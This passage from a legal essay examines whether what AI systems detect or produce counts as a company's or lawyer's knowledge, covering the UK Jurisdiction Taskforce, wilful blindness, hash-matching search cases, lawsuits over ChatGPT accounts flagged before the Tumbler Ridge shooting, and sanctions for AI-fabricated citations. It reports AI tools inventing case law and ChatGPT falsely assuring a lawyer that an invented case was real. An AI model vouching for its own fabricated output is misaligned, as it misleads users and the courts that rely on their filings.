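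Much would then depend on whether it was reasonable to take the risk. A company would have a good defence if it had tested 5,000 letters, found two small errors and had staff check every figure about past returns, but not if it had connected the system to its customer list without such testing or checks. Its position would weaken once an investor had complained about an invented return, because the managers who read the complaint would find it hard to say that they were unaware of the risk in the next letter.

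### The Taskforce on deceit and carelessness

Lawyers advising the cheated investors would probably be less worried than a prosecutor, because they could also sue for negligence. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's legal statement, by Lavy and colleagues, addresses such claims. It concerns harm that nobody caused deliberately and covers only private law. According to Slaughter and May's account of the statement, a claim for negligent misrepresentation should focus on the careless acts that allowed the false output, such as decisions about design, testing and deployment. An investor could therefore succeed without proving that anyone knew about the letter.

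The investor would first have to show that the company was responsible for the statement. The Taskforce thinks a court would probably treat a chatbot on a business's website as speaking for the business. But someone who only passes on AI-generated output as such, without any knowledge or belief about it, is probably not responsible for its accuracy. Letters that a company's system sends to investors in the company's name seem much more like the chatbot's statements.

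Deceit is harder to prove, because it requires a false statement made without belief in its truth and with the intention that somebody should believe it. The Taskforce suggests that a person is liable in deceit for an AI system's statement only if they knew enough about the statement's "parameters" and intended others to act on it, or were reckless about its truth. This test is narrower than a literal reading of "without belief in its truth". A company that has never seen a letter would easily satisfy the literal reading, because it has no belief about whether the letter is true.

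"Parameters" seems to mean the limits within which the system makes its statements, so the test resembles the majority's approach in *Quoine*. It would work well for a system that fills in a template. If a director writes "our fund returned at least 12% last year" and the software adds only the investor's name, the director knows everything that matters about the statement. An agent told to write whatever seems persuasive has hardly any parameters for the director to know. The investor would then probably have to prove recklessness, and the arguments about section 89 would arise again.

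The Taskforce concluded that English private law can largely deal with AI harms without a special liability regime, and Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) reports that this position changed little after public consultation. This does not contradict the Law Commission. Private law works fairly well here because a claimant can often rely on carelessness when nobody had a guilty mind. A prosecutor who must prove knowledge or recklessness can't rely on carelessness instead, and neither can an authority enforcing a duty that begins only when someone actually suspects something.

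### Choosing not to read the agent's notes

Companies could exploit a rule that requires human awareness by making sure that no human looks. The doctrine of wilful blindness exists to stop this. In *Global-Tech Appliances* (2011), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a wilfully blind defendant must believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and must take deliberate actions to avoid learning of it.

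According to Foley & Lardner's *Supreme Court Says Willful Blindness Can Satisfy Knowledge Requirement For Induced Infringment*, the case arose after Sunbeam, a competitor of SEB, asked the Hong Kong manufacturer Pentalpha to supply it with deep fryers. Pentalpha bought an SEB fryer and copied everything except its cosmetic features. It then asked an American patent attorney whether it could sell its version, but did not mention the copying. Arner (2011) writes in *A Summary of the Supreme Court's Global-Tech Appliances, Inc. v. SEB S.A* that the lower court had required only "deliberate indifference to a known risk" that a patent existed. The Supreme Court held that this was not enough, but it upheld the verdict against Pentalpha because the evidence satisfied its stricter test.

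A company could treat its AI agent as Pentalpha treated its attorney. If a bank manager believed that a customer was laundering money, hid the customer's foreign payments from the agent and then relied on its favourable review, both requirements for wilful blindness would be met. Hiding the payments would be evidence that the manager was trying to avoid confirming the laundering.

Leaving notes unread is a more common and more difficult case. A bank that bought an agent so that its staff wouldn't have to read thousands of notes a week is not wilfully blind just because they leave those notes unread. The staff have no particular belief about the unread notes, and they leave them unread to save time, not to avoid learning something. It would be different if a manager heard that the agent had linked a named customer to mule accounts four times, thought this was probably right, and told a colleague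 to delete the file unread.

A bank that knows its agent's record falls between these cases. In the earlier example, a reviewer cleared about 4,500 accounts, of which 18 were being used for laundering. If an agent had the same record and the bank's managers knew it, they would be practically certain that some of the closed files belonged to launderers. But the chance that any particular cleared customer was one would be only 0.4%, far from a high probability. Even if the managers ordered the notes destroyed, they would probably not be wilfully blind about the holder of the mule account, although a regulator would criticise the bank's controls.

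The managers' position would be much worse if they knew more about which notes mattered. Suppose an audit found that 60% of the closed accounts whose notes mentioned mule accounts were being used for laundering. A manager who accepted that finding and hid those notes from staff would believe that each of the accounts was probably criminal, even without knowing the customers' names. So a company's refusal to read can count as wilful blindness only if the company already has a belief about a particular customer, or about a group small and suspicious enough that the belief applies to each member.

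A refusal to read might also fail the second requirement, since leaving a file unopened is not obviously a "deliberate action". The False Claims Act is stricter with companies. As the Supreme Court describes it, deliberate ignorance under the Act requires only that a defendant be aware of a substantial risk and intentionally avoid taking steps to check. If a hospital knew that a fifth of its billing agent's claims were wrong and told staff not to open the agent's warnings before submitting the claims, it could be liable under the Act even though each claim was probably correct.

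Singaporean judges treat wilful blindness as actual knowledge, but only if the party had a "real reason" to suppose that there was a mistake and was in fact "privy to" that reason. If only the AI agent has seen the reason, the company is privy to it only if the law attributes what the agent perceived to the company.

### What this means for the bank

Wilful blindness matters less to the British duty to report than to rules that require knowledge, because suspicion is enough to trigger the duty. An employee who thinks it highly probable that a customer is laundering money already suspects him, and must report that suspicion whether or not she then avoids reading the agent's note. If she has no suspicion to begin with, she can't be wilfully blind. Where the law does require knowledge, the doctrine stops people from escaping liability by choosing not to confirm what they suspect.

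Recklessness doesn't help a prosecutor much either. A bank might be reckless in using an agent that it knows misses a third of launderers, but section 330 of the Proceeds of Crime Act 2002 does not mention recklessness. Knowing that the agent makes mistakes is also different from suspecting a particular customer whose alert it closed. The Act's closest equivalent to constructive knowledge is its reasonable-grounds test, and even that requires the information to have come to the accused.

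Timing, however, helps the bank less than it helped B2C2. Boonen's email came too late to matter because the contracts already existed when he sent it, but the duty to report can arise after a transaction is complete. If an employee reads the agent's note and thinks it may well be right, she must report the customer as soon as practicable, even if the money left the country hours before.

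## How courts and statutes have treated machines that detect or are deceived

It is unclear whether what the agent detected at 02:00 has any legal effect if no employee reads its note. Judges and legislators have dealt with similar questions when people lied to machines and when software detected an illegal image or a dangerous conversation before anyone had looked at it.

### Lying to a machine

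English lawyers used to think that nobody could deceive a machine, because deceiving someone means making them believe something false, and a machine has no mind and so cannot believe anything. *Davies v Flackett*, a criminal case from 1973, is one authority for this view. A man with a stolen bank card could therefore commit an offence of deception by handing it to a shop assistant, but not by putting it into a machine.

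In 2004, the prevailing view was still that only people could be deceived. The High Court cited *Davies v Flackett* that year in the case of Matthew Holmes, whom Germany wanted to extradite on suspicion of deception. The judges had to interpret the English offence of obtaining a money transfer by deception, as LCCSA's *Matthew Darren Holmes v (1) Governor of Brixton Prison* (2004) records. Computers by then handled many money transfers, so the rule left an obvious gap.

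Parliament closed the gap with the Fraud Act 2006. Under section 2, a person commits fraud by dishonestly making a false representation, knowing that it is or might be untrue or misleading, and intending to make a gain or cause a loss. The prosecutor doesn't have to prove that anybody believed it. Subsection (5) adds that a representation "may be regarded as made" if someone enters it into a machine or program that handles communications, even if no human is involved. The Law Commission had thought such a provision unnecessary, although it accepted that the law was unclear.

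Lawyers call this a deeming provision because it tells courts to treat something as having happened whether or not it did. The offence depends on what the liar knew and intended, and typing a lie into a machine counts as telling a lie. Parliament therefore didn't have to decide whether machines can believe things.

The Act is therefore a weak precedent for saying that a machine can suspect a customer. The guilty mind in fraud still belongs to a human. Some reformers want Parliament to go much further and deem a bank to suspect whatever its software has flagged, so that the statute itself would supply the mental element.

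A High Court judge reached a similar result in a civil case without relying on the Act. cyb3rcrim3's *Defrauding a machine* (2007) describes the case, which involved a scheme that let members of an airline pilots' association buy new Renaults at a discount. A company called FleetPro sent 217 orders through Renault's system, but only three came from members, and FleetPro's director had placed the other 214. The judge saw no objection in principle to holding that someone can make a fraudulent statement to a machine, if the machine would have processed the transaction differently with the correct information.

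This test depends on what the machine does with information, much like Chopra and White's condition that an agent must be able to use information. If Renault can say it was deceived because its software acted on a lie, it has a harder time saying it learned nothing when its software detects one. The two positions aren't strictly inconsistent, since relying on a statement is different from knowing a fact. But a court might reasonably ask why the software should be treated as acting for the company only when that helps the company.

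### Software that recognises an illegal image

Technology companies find many images of child sexual abuse by comparing hash values, which are short strings of characters that an algorithm computes from files. At Google, a trained reviewer first looks at an image and decides that it appears to be illegal. Google then stores the image's hash value, apparently without keeping the image. If someone later uploads a file with the same hash value, it is probably a copy of the image the reviewer saw. Sometimes an employee opens the new file to check, but in many cases Google's software automatically reports it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, a non-profit clearing house that passes reports to the police.

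A report can therefore reach the police before anyone looks at the file. In *United States v. Johnson* (2026), the D.C. Circuit described how Google's software sent 19 reports about one user to the clearing house in October 2020. The clearing house's computers examined the reports and forwarded them, and a detective in Washington opened the first few files that December.

American judges disagree about whether the detective needs a warrant. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution generally requires the government to get a warrant before a search, but it does not restrict private companies. Under the private-search doctrine, the police may repeat a search that a private party has already made, as long as they do not search more than that party did.

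Two Supreme Court cases show how far the government can go without a warrant after a private search. In *Jacobsen* (1984), FedEx employees opened a damaged package and found bags of white powder. A federal agent could look inside again without a warrant because it was virtually certain that he would find nothing else significant. In *Walter* (1980), a company received some films by mistake, and its employees read the explicit labels on the boxes. The FBI needed a warrant to watch the films because the employees had not watched them.

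A hash match could resemble either case. In *United States v. William Miller* (2020), the Sixth Circuit thought it was like the opened package. (The circuits are federal appeal courts for different parts of the country, and none has to follow another's rulings.) Google's software had matched two files attached to an email, and a detective opened them without a warrant. The judges held that Google's search with its "digital eyes" made it virtually certain that the detective would see only what a Google employee had already seen. They reached this conclusion partly because a computer compares files more thoroughly than a person glancing at a picture.

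The defendant had not disputed that hash matching was reliable, so the court relied on published estimates. One put the chance of two different files sharing a hash value at less than one in a billion, and another at one in 9.2 quintillion. The gap between these figures matters because companies make so many comparisons. If a company compared a billion innocent files with a million stored hash values, the first estimate would imply up to about a million false matches, while the second would imply about a one in 9,200 chance of even one.

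Both estimates may be wrong for Google, whose managers have said that its software finds "exact or very similar" images. The chance that two different files share an exact fingerprint is weak evidence of how often software wrongly judges two files to be similar.

The Fifth Circuit, in an earlier case, and the Eleventh, in *United States v. Brillhart* (2026), agreed with the Sixth. Three other courts have disagreed. In the Ninth Circuit's *United States v. Wilson* (2021), Google had reported four images with a code meaning they showed a sex act involving a young child. The court likened the code to the labels in *Walter*. It called it critical that no Google employee had opened the defendant's files, and held that the officer who opened them learned a great deal that Google could not have told him.

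The Second Circuit reached the same conclusion in *United States v. Maher* (2024). It thought a match might well give the police "strong probable cause" for a warrant. But even if the two files were virtually certain to be identical, an officer who opened the second one would go further than Google had. The court also said that the government must prove the technology reliable if it uses a match to justify a warrantless search.

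In the Fourth Circuit's *United States v. Lowers* (2026), the government offered no evidence of how accurate Google's algorithm was in practice. The D.C. Circuit avoided the main question. Google's software could also flag a video that differed slightly from a known one or contained only part of it, and its judges knew of no court that had applied the private-search doctrine to an inexact match.

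| Court | Does a match stand in for a human having looked? | What happened to the conviction |
|---|---|---|
| Sixth Circuit, 2020 | Yes | Upheld |
| Ninth Circuit, 2021 | No | Set aside |
| Second Circuit, 2024 | No | Upheld, because the police had acted in good faith |
| Fourth Circuit, 2026 | No | Upheld, because the evidence was only remotely connected to the search |
| Eleventh Circuit, 2026 | Yes | Upheld |
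| D.C. Circuit, 2026 | Undecided | Upheld, because the detective had later relied on a magistrate's advice |

The Eleventh Circuit rejected the comparison with a label, reasoning that an algorithm computes the hash value from the file's own data, so the hash value "is the content". The court was right about where the hash value comes from but overstated what it reveals. A fingerprint at a burglary can identify a man whose prints are on file, but it does not show what he looks like. A match shows which image a user has, but nobody can reconstruct the image from the hash value. If Google has not kept the original, it can tell the police only the general category of the contents.

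The judges who required a warrant were therefore right that the officer learned something new by looking. Better software cannot settle whether that should matter, because it depends on how much privacy a person should have in a file that is almost certainly illegal.

Even the decisions that favour the police give limited support for treating an AI agent's conclusion as human knowledge. A Google employee had already looked at the original image, and the software only recognised it again. The Eleventh Circuit expressly left open whether a private search must involve a human at some stage. By contrast, nobody had looked at the transfers through the mule account, and the bank's agent was judging new facts. That is more like deciding that an unfamiliar image is illegal than recognising a known one.

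One judge in *Johnson* would have gone further, mainly because Google had warned its users that it would look for such material and report it, so the defendant could not reasonably expect privacy. He also compared the software to sniffer dogs, which humans train to detect drugs, and wrote that "Dogs are not human and neither are algorithms". But the comparison doesn't show that anyone knows what a dog has smelled before its handler notices it react.

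The Sixth Circuit accepted that Google's software could stand in for a human searcher, but it did not treat software as a person for every purpose. The defendant also argued that he had a constitutional right to cross-examine whoever had produced part of the clearing house's report. The court rejected this argument because the right applies only to witnesses, meaning people, and the clearing house's automated systems had entered the information he objected to.

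### What an online host knows

Under 18 USC 2258A, an American online provider must report these images as soon as reasonably possible after it obtains "actual knowledge" of facts or circumstances from which there is an apparent violation of the law. It does not have to search for them, but it can be fined for knowingly and wilfully failing to report. The Fourth Circuit read "apparent" broadly enough to include images that may turn out to be lawful. A provider must therefore report once it knows facts that point to an offence, even if it does not know whether anyone committed one.

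None of the six hash-matching decisions settles whether a match that no employee has seen gives a provider actual knowledge, but some of the judges wrote as if it does. The Ninth Circuit said that federal law required Google to report the four images, even though its decision depended on nobody at Google having opened them. Google had already reported the images, so the court did not need to decide whether the law required it to. A provider accused of failing to report could still argue that actual knowledge requires a person.

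That argument would be weak for a provider that ignored its matches. Managers who knew that nearly every match was correct, and told staff not to look at the flagged files, would believe that each file was probably illegal. That is much closer to wilful blindness than leaving a bank agent's routine notes unread. A provider that never installed the software would be safer, because it has no duty to search.

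The European Union has tried not to penalise companies for searching for illegal material. Under its Digital Services Act, a host (a service that stores material for its users) is not liable for illegal material unless it has actual knowledge of it. In claims for damages, a host can also be liable if it is aware of facts that make the illegality apparent. A host keeps its protection if it acts quickly once it has this knowledge or awareness.

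In *YouTube and Cyando* (2021), the EU Court of Justice interpreted almost identical wording in an earlier law. A music producer had sued over recordings on YouTube, and the publisher Elsevier had sued the file-hosting company Cyando. The court held that a host has the relevant knowledge only if it knows about specific illegal material. Knowing in general that users upload such material is not enough, and neither is indexing and recommending videos automatically. The court also said that YouTube did not acquire knowledge of and control over its videos just by using technology to detect copyright infringement. Otherwise, companies that tried to stop infringement would lose their protection from liability.

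This reasoning is sensible, but it concerns the decision to use detection software more than the results. If the software identifies an upload as a copy of a protected recording, the host has specific information. Even if the match is perfectly accurate, the host may not know that the upload is illegal, because the user might have a licence. By contrast, an accurate match to an image of child abuse can establish illegality, because no licence could make the image lawful.

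The Digital Services Act adds that a host does not lose its protection merely because it investigates voluntarily and in good faith. It also contains a deeming rule similar to the one in the Fraud Act. A notice about a specific item counts as giving the host actual knowledge if a diligent host could see from the notice, without a detailed legal examination, that the item was illegal. The rule does not require a human to have read the notice, so a host probably could not avoid the rule by letting software process its inbox. No equivalent rule covers what the host's own software detects.

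Another provision of the Act is closer to a duty to report suspicion. A host that becomes aware of information giving rise to a suspicion of a crime threatening someone's life or safety must promptly inform the authorities. The Act does not say whether a host "becomes aware" of something when only its software has detected it.

### Flagged conversations with ChatGPT

In February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, disclosed that it had banned an account of hers in June 2025. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026), the company said systems that scan for misuse had detected the account.

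The Associated Press (2026) reported that the parents of a critically wounded girl sued OpenAI in March, alleging that it had known about plans for a mass attack. In April they and other families filed new lawsuits, and Futurism reported that the girl's family had replaced its original claim. According to Michigan Public (2026), her complaint alleges that an automated system flagged the attacker's account for "gun violence activity and planning", and that a safety team reviewed the conversations and urged managers to notify the authorities, but the managers only deactivated the account. The complaint also alleges that the attacker later opened a second account and continued the conversations.

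More complaints, filed in September, allege that OpenAI's investigators had found a "credible threat of gun violence against real people" and recommended telling the Canadian police, but that the company's global affairs team, which handles public relations, overruled them. OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety in Canadian mass shooting* (2026) also reports that OpenAI says it did not learn of the second account until after the shooting.

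OpenAI has said that it considered alerting the police about the attacker but did not. Mother Jones' *Victims Allege OpenAI Is Responsible for Mass Shooting* (2026) reports that some members of OpenAI's safety team had urged it to. If this is right, people at OpenAI had read the conversations from the attacker's first account, so for that account the families do not need a court to decide what a machine can know. The dispute would be about how serious the threat appeared and whether the company had a legal duty to warn anyone.

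The second account is harder. If neither OpenAI's staff nor its software noticed it, the families would have to argue that the company should have noticed it. But if the software had flagged it and nobody had looked, a court might have to decide whether the flag gave OpenAI knowledge.

An earlier lawsuit comes closer to raising that question. In August 2025 the family of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after months of conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI. *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, published by the family's law firm, Edelson, says the complaint alleged that OpenAI's monitoring system had repeatedly flagged his messages and that no meaningful intervention followed. This allegation does not depend on any employee having read the flags.

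The family might win a negligence claim without proving that OpenAI knew anything. A court could ask what a reasonable company would have done with a system that detected signs of danger, and it might have had someone review the flagged messages. OpenAI could reply that such flags are often wrong, as financial alerts are. Someone writing a crime novel could trigger a warning about gun violence every day for a year, so repeated flags are strong evidence only if the messages give separate reasons for concern.

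Courts do not appear to have ruled yet on whether an automated flag gives a developer knowledge. A federal judge in San Francisco allowed another case against OpenAI, over a murder-suicide, to continue. He decided only that the federal case did not have to give way to a similar one in state court, according to Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*.

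### Applying these cases to the bank's agent

The Ninth Circuit refused to treat Google's software as a human observer because doing so would have allowed the police to search without a warrant. The case gives a bank little support for arguing that it learned nothing from a note that nobody opened. A reporting duty exists to get information to the authorities, so its purpose favours finding that the bank did learn what the note said.

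The prosecutor's best point is that software can provide strong grounds for believing something before any human has checked, which the Second Circuit accepted while still requiring a warrant. This helps the prosecutor under an objective test, such as the American duty to report when a bank has reason to suspect. Under a rule that requires actual suspicion, it shows only that an employee who read the note would have had good reason to be suspicious.

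The agent's note would also have to be reliable enough to provide those grounds, and it is much less reliable than a hash match. But it is more specific than the general awareness that the EU court thought insufficient, because it identified one account and described what was wrong with that account.

The EU court's concern about discouraging detection applies less to banks. YouTube could have responded to a stricter rule by searching less, but a bank has to monitor its customers, so it could not simply stop looking if its software's findings were treated as knowledge. It might still choose a less sensitive system or raise the threshold for an alert, and a regulator would have to watch for that.

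## Reasonable inquiry carried out by software

At 02:00 the bank's agent noticed a pattern, opened the customer's records, compared the transfers with known crimes and reached a conclusion, much as a human reviewer would. A duty to make reasonable inquiries concerns conduct like this, so it is easier to apply to AI agents than a duty that depends on suspicion. But it raises the practical questions of whether the person who has the duty may leave the inquiry to software, and what would show that the software's inquiry was good enough.

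American judges have had a lot of practice with both questions, because lawyers keep filing court documents that cite cases an AI system invented.

### What a lawyer's signature certifies

Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires a lawyer to sign every paper filed for a client in an American federal civil case. By presenting the paper, the lawyer certifies, among other things, that its legal arguments have a basis in existing law or a serious argument for changing it, and that its factual claims have evidence behind them or probably will. The lawyer certifies this to the best of their knowledge and belief, "formed after an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances" (as reproduced by Justia).

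The rule therefore requires both a state of mind and conduct, so an honest belief is not enough without the inquiry. *Reasonable Inquiry* (1985), a law review article, traces part of this idea to Joseph Story, a nineteenth-century Supreme Court judge. According to the article, Story thought a lawyer who signed a document vouched for its substance, although in the older sources he cited, the lawyer vouched only for its form. When the federal rules took effect in 1938, a lawyer only had to believe there was good ground for the document. A 1983 amendment added the inquiry, so honest carelessness was no longer a defence.

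A reasonable inquiry can take very little time. In *Business Guides, Inc. v. Chromatic Communications Enterprises, Inc.* (1991), a publisher of trade directories had planted errors in its listings to catch anyone who copied them. It accused a rival of copying ten of these errors. The trial judge's law clerk spent an hour telephoning the businesses and found that nine of the ten entries contained no error. The U.S. Supreme Court held the publisher, which had signed court papers itself, to the same objective standard as a lawyer.

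Two years earlier, in *Pavelic & LeFlore v. Marvel Entertainment Group* (1989), the court had to decide who is responsible for a bad inquiry. Ray LeFlore represented a man who said Marvel and others had used his film script without permission. The defendants pointed to documents that gave them the rights, and LeFlore alleged they had forged his client's signatures. The trial judge found that LeFlore had not properly investigated the forgery claim and imposed a $100,000 penalty, which he eventually split between LeFlore and his law firm.

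The Supreme Court held that the only lawyer who could be liable was the individual who signed, not the firm. Justice Scalia wrote that a lawyer who signs represents that he "personally has applied his own judgment", and cannot leave that judgment to a trusted subordinate or a partner. Justice Marshall dissented, arguing that penalising firms would encourage them to monitor their lawyers, and that a firm and an individual could both be responsible. The rule-makers adopted his view in 1993, and a firm now ordinarily shares responsibility for its lawyers' violations. But the certificate still concerns the knowledge and belief of the person who presents the paper.

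Under *Pavelic*, a lawyer can't delegate the final judgment that the document is sound. Scalia can't have meant that the signer must also do all the research, since junior lawyers have always found cases for senior ones and lawyers have used searchable databases for decades. Software can find the cases on the same terms as a junior lawyer, provided that the signer then does enough to form that judgment.

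### The invented citations

In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), the lawyer Steven Schwartz used ChatGPT to research a passenger's injury claim against an airline. Schwartz was not admitted to practise in that court, so Peter LoDuca, a colleague of more than 25 years, signed the filing. LoDuca had not read any of the cases it cited, and several did not exist. Judge Kevin Castel saw nothing inherently improper in using a reliable AI tool, but said that lawyers remain responsible for the accuracy of what they file. He fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 jointly.

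The case also shows that a court applying a duty of inquiry may still have to examine a lawyer's state of mind. If the other side asks for a penalty under Rule 11, the lawyer normally has 21 days to withdraw the document first. A lawyer doesn't get this chance when the judge raises the matter unprompted, so federal judges in New York then look for bad faith before imposing a penalty. Castel found bad faith here. Schwartz had searched for one of the cases elsewhere and failed to find it, so he was aware of a high probability that it did not exist, and he avoided confirming this, which amounts to wilful blindness. If the lawyers had only been careless, and had admitted the mistake when the airline first pointed it out, they might have escaped a penalty.

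*Amending Rule 11 for the Generative AI Era* (Rodriguez, 2026) proposes to drop the bad-faith requirement, remove the 21-day protection for invented authorities and clarify what reasonable inquiry means for AI output. There is a good argument for the second change, since withdrawing a false citation doesn't restore the hours the other side spent looking for a case that doesn't exist.

Many of the later rulings deal with excuses, a common one being that somebody else was supposed to check. Law360's *4 Attys Sanctioned Over AI Hallucinations In Legal Brief* describes a Kansas patent case in which almost everyone could have made that excuse. One lawyer had instructions to make limited edits and not to review the substance. Two others signed without reading the documents. A fourth read them but didn't check the citations, even though he had found a wrong one in an earlier brief. Judge Robinson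 held that each lawyer had a duty under Rule 11 and that a reasonable inquiry would have exposed the errors.

In another case, the lawyers blamed a law clerk for filing the wrong draft. The judge called this a "blame game" in a ruling of 31 March 2026. According to *Checking For AI Errors Is Now A Two Way Street* (Barago, 2026), the judge held that lawyers who file a document must read the cases they cite and review their subordinates' work. The lawyers and their firms had to pay for the time their opponent spent identifying the fabricated citations.

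Not understanding the technology is no better an excuse. NWSidebar's *Federal Court* (2026) reports on *Ledoux v. Outliers*, in which a lawyer in Washington State filed dozens of inaccurate citations and blamed her unfamiliarity with two popular AI tools. The court penalised her anyway. This seems right, since a lawyer has more reason to check a tool's output when she doesn't know how reliable the tool is.

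The penalties vary widely. According to the legal AI vendor Vaquill, a federal appeal court fined a lawyer $2,500 in *Fletcher v. Experian* (2026) for a brief with 16 fabricated quotations and five other serious misstatements. In an Oregon case, the fines and fees came to $110,204.38. A local lawyer who had not signed the briefs had to pay $14,205.66 of that because he had failed to take a meaningful part in the case. Some lawyers repeat the mistake after being penalised. In *Bunce v. Visual Technology Innovations*, described by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a lawyer whom the court had already penalised for citing made-up cases had to explain why another appeared in his next filing.

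### Asking one AI tool to check another

Schwartz checked one of the cases by asking ChatGPT, which had supplied it, whether it was real. ChatGPT replied that it was and that he could find it on the leading legal databases. This was not much of an inquiry, because his only source was the one he was checking.

The lawyer in *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025), a California Court of Appeal case, made a more serious attempt to check his work with software. He wrote his own drafts, had ChatGPT improve them and then ran the results through other AI tools to look for errors. He didn't read the final version. Of the 23 case quotations in his opening brief, 21 were fabricated. The court fined him $10,000 and held that no filed document should contain a citation that the responsible lawyer has not personally read and verified. *Noland* was not decided under Rule 11, but its holding directly rejects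 relying on software alone to verify citations.

The lawyer in *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue* (2026) also said that he had used several AI tools to cross-check his citations. The New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage* counts 13 fake citations in that case and eight real cases with fictitious quotations. The lawyer then filed more false citations, some in his response to the order to explain the first ones. National Law Review's *Court Sanctions Highlight Potential Risks of Using Unchecked AI in Litigation* (2026) reports that Judge Katherine Polk Failla did not object to using AI for research and writing, but imposed a penalty that ended the case because the lawyer had repeatedly refused to verify his work, so his client lost without a trial.

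None of these judges had to consider a well-designed system in which one AI tool checks another. Suppose a drafting tool invents one citation in 50, and a checking tool catches 90% of the invented ones. In a brief with 30 citations, the checking tool reduces the chance that at least one invented citation remains from about 45% to about 6%. That is a large improvement, but a person with access to a legal database could look up all 30 in an hour or so, which makes the remaining risk hard to call reasonable.

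As with repeated checks of an alert, a second tool helps less if it makes the same mistakes as the first. A second model may accept an invented case because its name, court and date look plausible. A program that looks up each citation in an official database is a much better check because it doesn't rely on plausibility, but it can confirm only that the case exists. The court may have held the opposite of what the case is cited for, so someone still has to read the decision.

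What is "reasonable under the circumstances" can change, and judges could relax their position as the tools improve. If a tool invented only one citation in a million, looking each one up might seem as unnecessary as checking a calculator by hand. A lawyer could then argue that choosing and testing the tool was the inquiry. The strict wording of *Noland* would not allow this argument, and NYSBA's *Avoiding Sanctions in the Gen AI Era* likewise describes the lawyer's duties of competence, supervision and candour as ones that AI cannot displace. For now, reading a case takes so little effort compared with the harm of a false citation that the courts have had no reason to consider a substitute.

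### Ayinde and the Civil Justice Council

English judges reached much the same position in *Ayinde -v- London Borough of Haringey, and Al-Haroun -v- Qatar National Bank* (2025). In *Ayinde*, a barrister acting for a homeless man cited several cases that did not exist. Mosby notes in *Frederick Ayinde, R (on the application of) v The London Borough* that the barrister could not explain to the court's satisfaction how this had happened. In *Al-Haroun*, a solicitor filed a witness statement full of false authorities after relying on research his client had done with AI.

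The High Court held that lawyers who use AI for legal research must check the results against authoritative sources, such as official law reports or the government's database of legislation. A lawyer who relies on someone else's research has the same duty, whether it came from a trainee, an internet search or, as in *Al-Haroun*, the client. Under this approach, how the research was done matters little, because the lawyer must make the same check afterwards.

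According to Kingsley Napley's *Judgment handed down in "fake cases" judicial review* (2025), the hearing focused on whether the court should start contempt proceedings, which can end in prison. Contempt of this kind depends on what the lawyer knew or believed. The judges thought the barrister's conduct was serious enough to meet the threshold for such proceedings, but they decided not to start them. They did not think the solicitor had realised the cases were false, so his conduct did not meet the threshold. Both lawyers had failed to make a proper inquiry, and the court referred them to their regulators.

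The Civil Justice Council advises on civil procedure in England and Wales. Its consultation paper, *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents* (2026), proposed that lawyers should not have to declare that they had used AI to prepare ordinary pleadings and written arguments, as long as the document carries the name of a lawyer who takes professional responsibility for it. The paper gave the example of Garfield Law, an English firm that uses AI to produce simple court documents. The firm's regulator insisted that named solicitors remain accountable for the documents.

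The Civil Justice Council also worried that requiring lawyers to name the AI tool might suggest that responsibility had moved from the lawyer to the tool. Declarations in general carry this risk, because a lawyer who writes "prepared with AI assistance" can warn the judge this way without checking anything. Some American judges avoid the problem by requiring verification as well as disclosure. The Council cites a magistrate judge in Pennsylvania who requires anyone using generative AI to disclose it and certify that they have verified every citation.

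The Council kept to its position in its final report of October 2026. Local Government Lawyer's *Civil Justice Council calls for new practice direction on AI use* reports that the Council made 15 recommendations, including a new practice direction (a set of detailed court rules), and rejected a general duty to declare AI use or name the tools. It did propose declarations for witnesses. Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use"* (2026) explains that witnesses of fact would have to declare that AI had not generated or influenced the substance of their statements, while expert witnesses would have to declare such use and give enough detail for the other side to test their evidence.

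The Council was right to treat witnesses differently, because a later check can't always repair a bad process. A lawyer can check a citation against the law reports, and if it matches, it doesn't matter who or what found it, but nobody can look up a witness's memory in the same way. If an AI tool changes "I think the car was going fairly fast" to "the car was travelling at excessive speed", the witness may read the new sentence, agree with it and sign. The signature then gives little protection, because the witness may no longer be sure which words were their own.

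### Searching a million documents

Before a trial, each side usually has to search its own files for relevant documents and hand them over. English lawyers call this disclosure, and Americans call it discovery. A large company may have millions of emails to search. Judges have let software do much of the searching for more than a decade, even though nobody reads most of the documents it rejects.

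Andrew Peck was the first American judge to approve the practice in a published decision, *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe* (2012), an employment case unrelated to the money-laundering decision of a similar name. The defendants had about three million emails. Lawyers would label a sample of them as relevant or irrelevant, the software would learn from those labels and sort the rest, and the lawyers would correct it over several rounds. At the end, they would read a random sample of the rejected emails to see what the software had missed.

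American lawyers also sign their responses to document requests, certifying that they made a reasonable inquiry. The plaintiffs objected that no lawyer could certify the software's results as complete. Peck replied that the signature on such a response does not certify completeness. In *Rio Tinto v. Vale* (2015), he wrote that courts would by then allow a party to use this kind of software if it wanted to, and that it would be wrong to hold the software to a higher standard than keyword or manual searches.

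That comparison helps the software a good deal, because people are not very good at finding relevant documents. In a 1985 study, David Blair and M. E. Maron tested lawyers searching about 40,000 documents from a case about a railway accident. The lawyers thought they had found at least 75% of the relevant documents, but they had found about 20%.

The usual measure of such a search is recall, the share of all relevant documents that the search found. Nobody knows the total number of relevant documents, so the lawyers have to estimate it. Suppose the software has found 7,200 relevant documents and set aside 900,000 others as irrelevant.

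1. The lawyers draw a random sample of 1,500 from the documents that the software set aside, and read them.
2. They find 3 relevant ones, which is 0.2% of the sample.
3. If the same share holds for all 900,000, the software missed about 1,800 relevant documents.
4. The total number of relevant documents is then about 7,200 + 1,800 = 9,000.
5. Recall is 7,200 ÷ 9,000, or 80%.

A party could truthfully describe the same search by saying that 99.8% of the documents it set aside were irrelevant or that it missed a fifth of the relevant ones, but the first description sounds far better.

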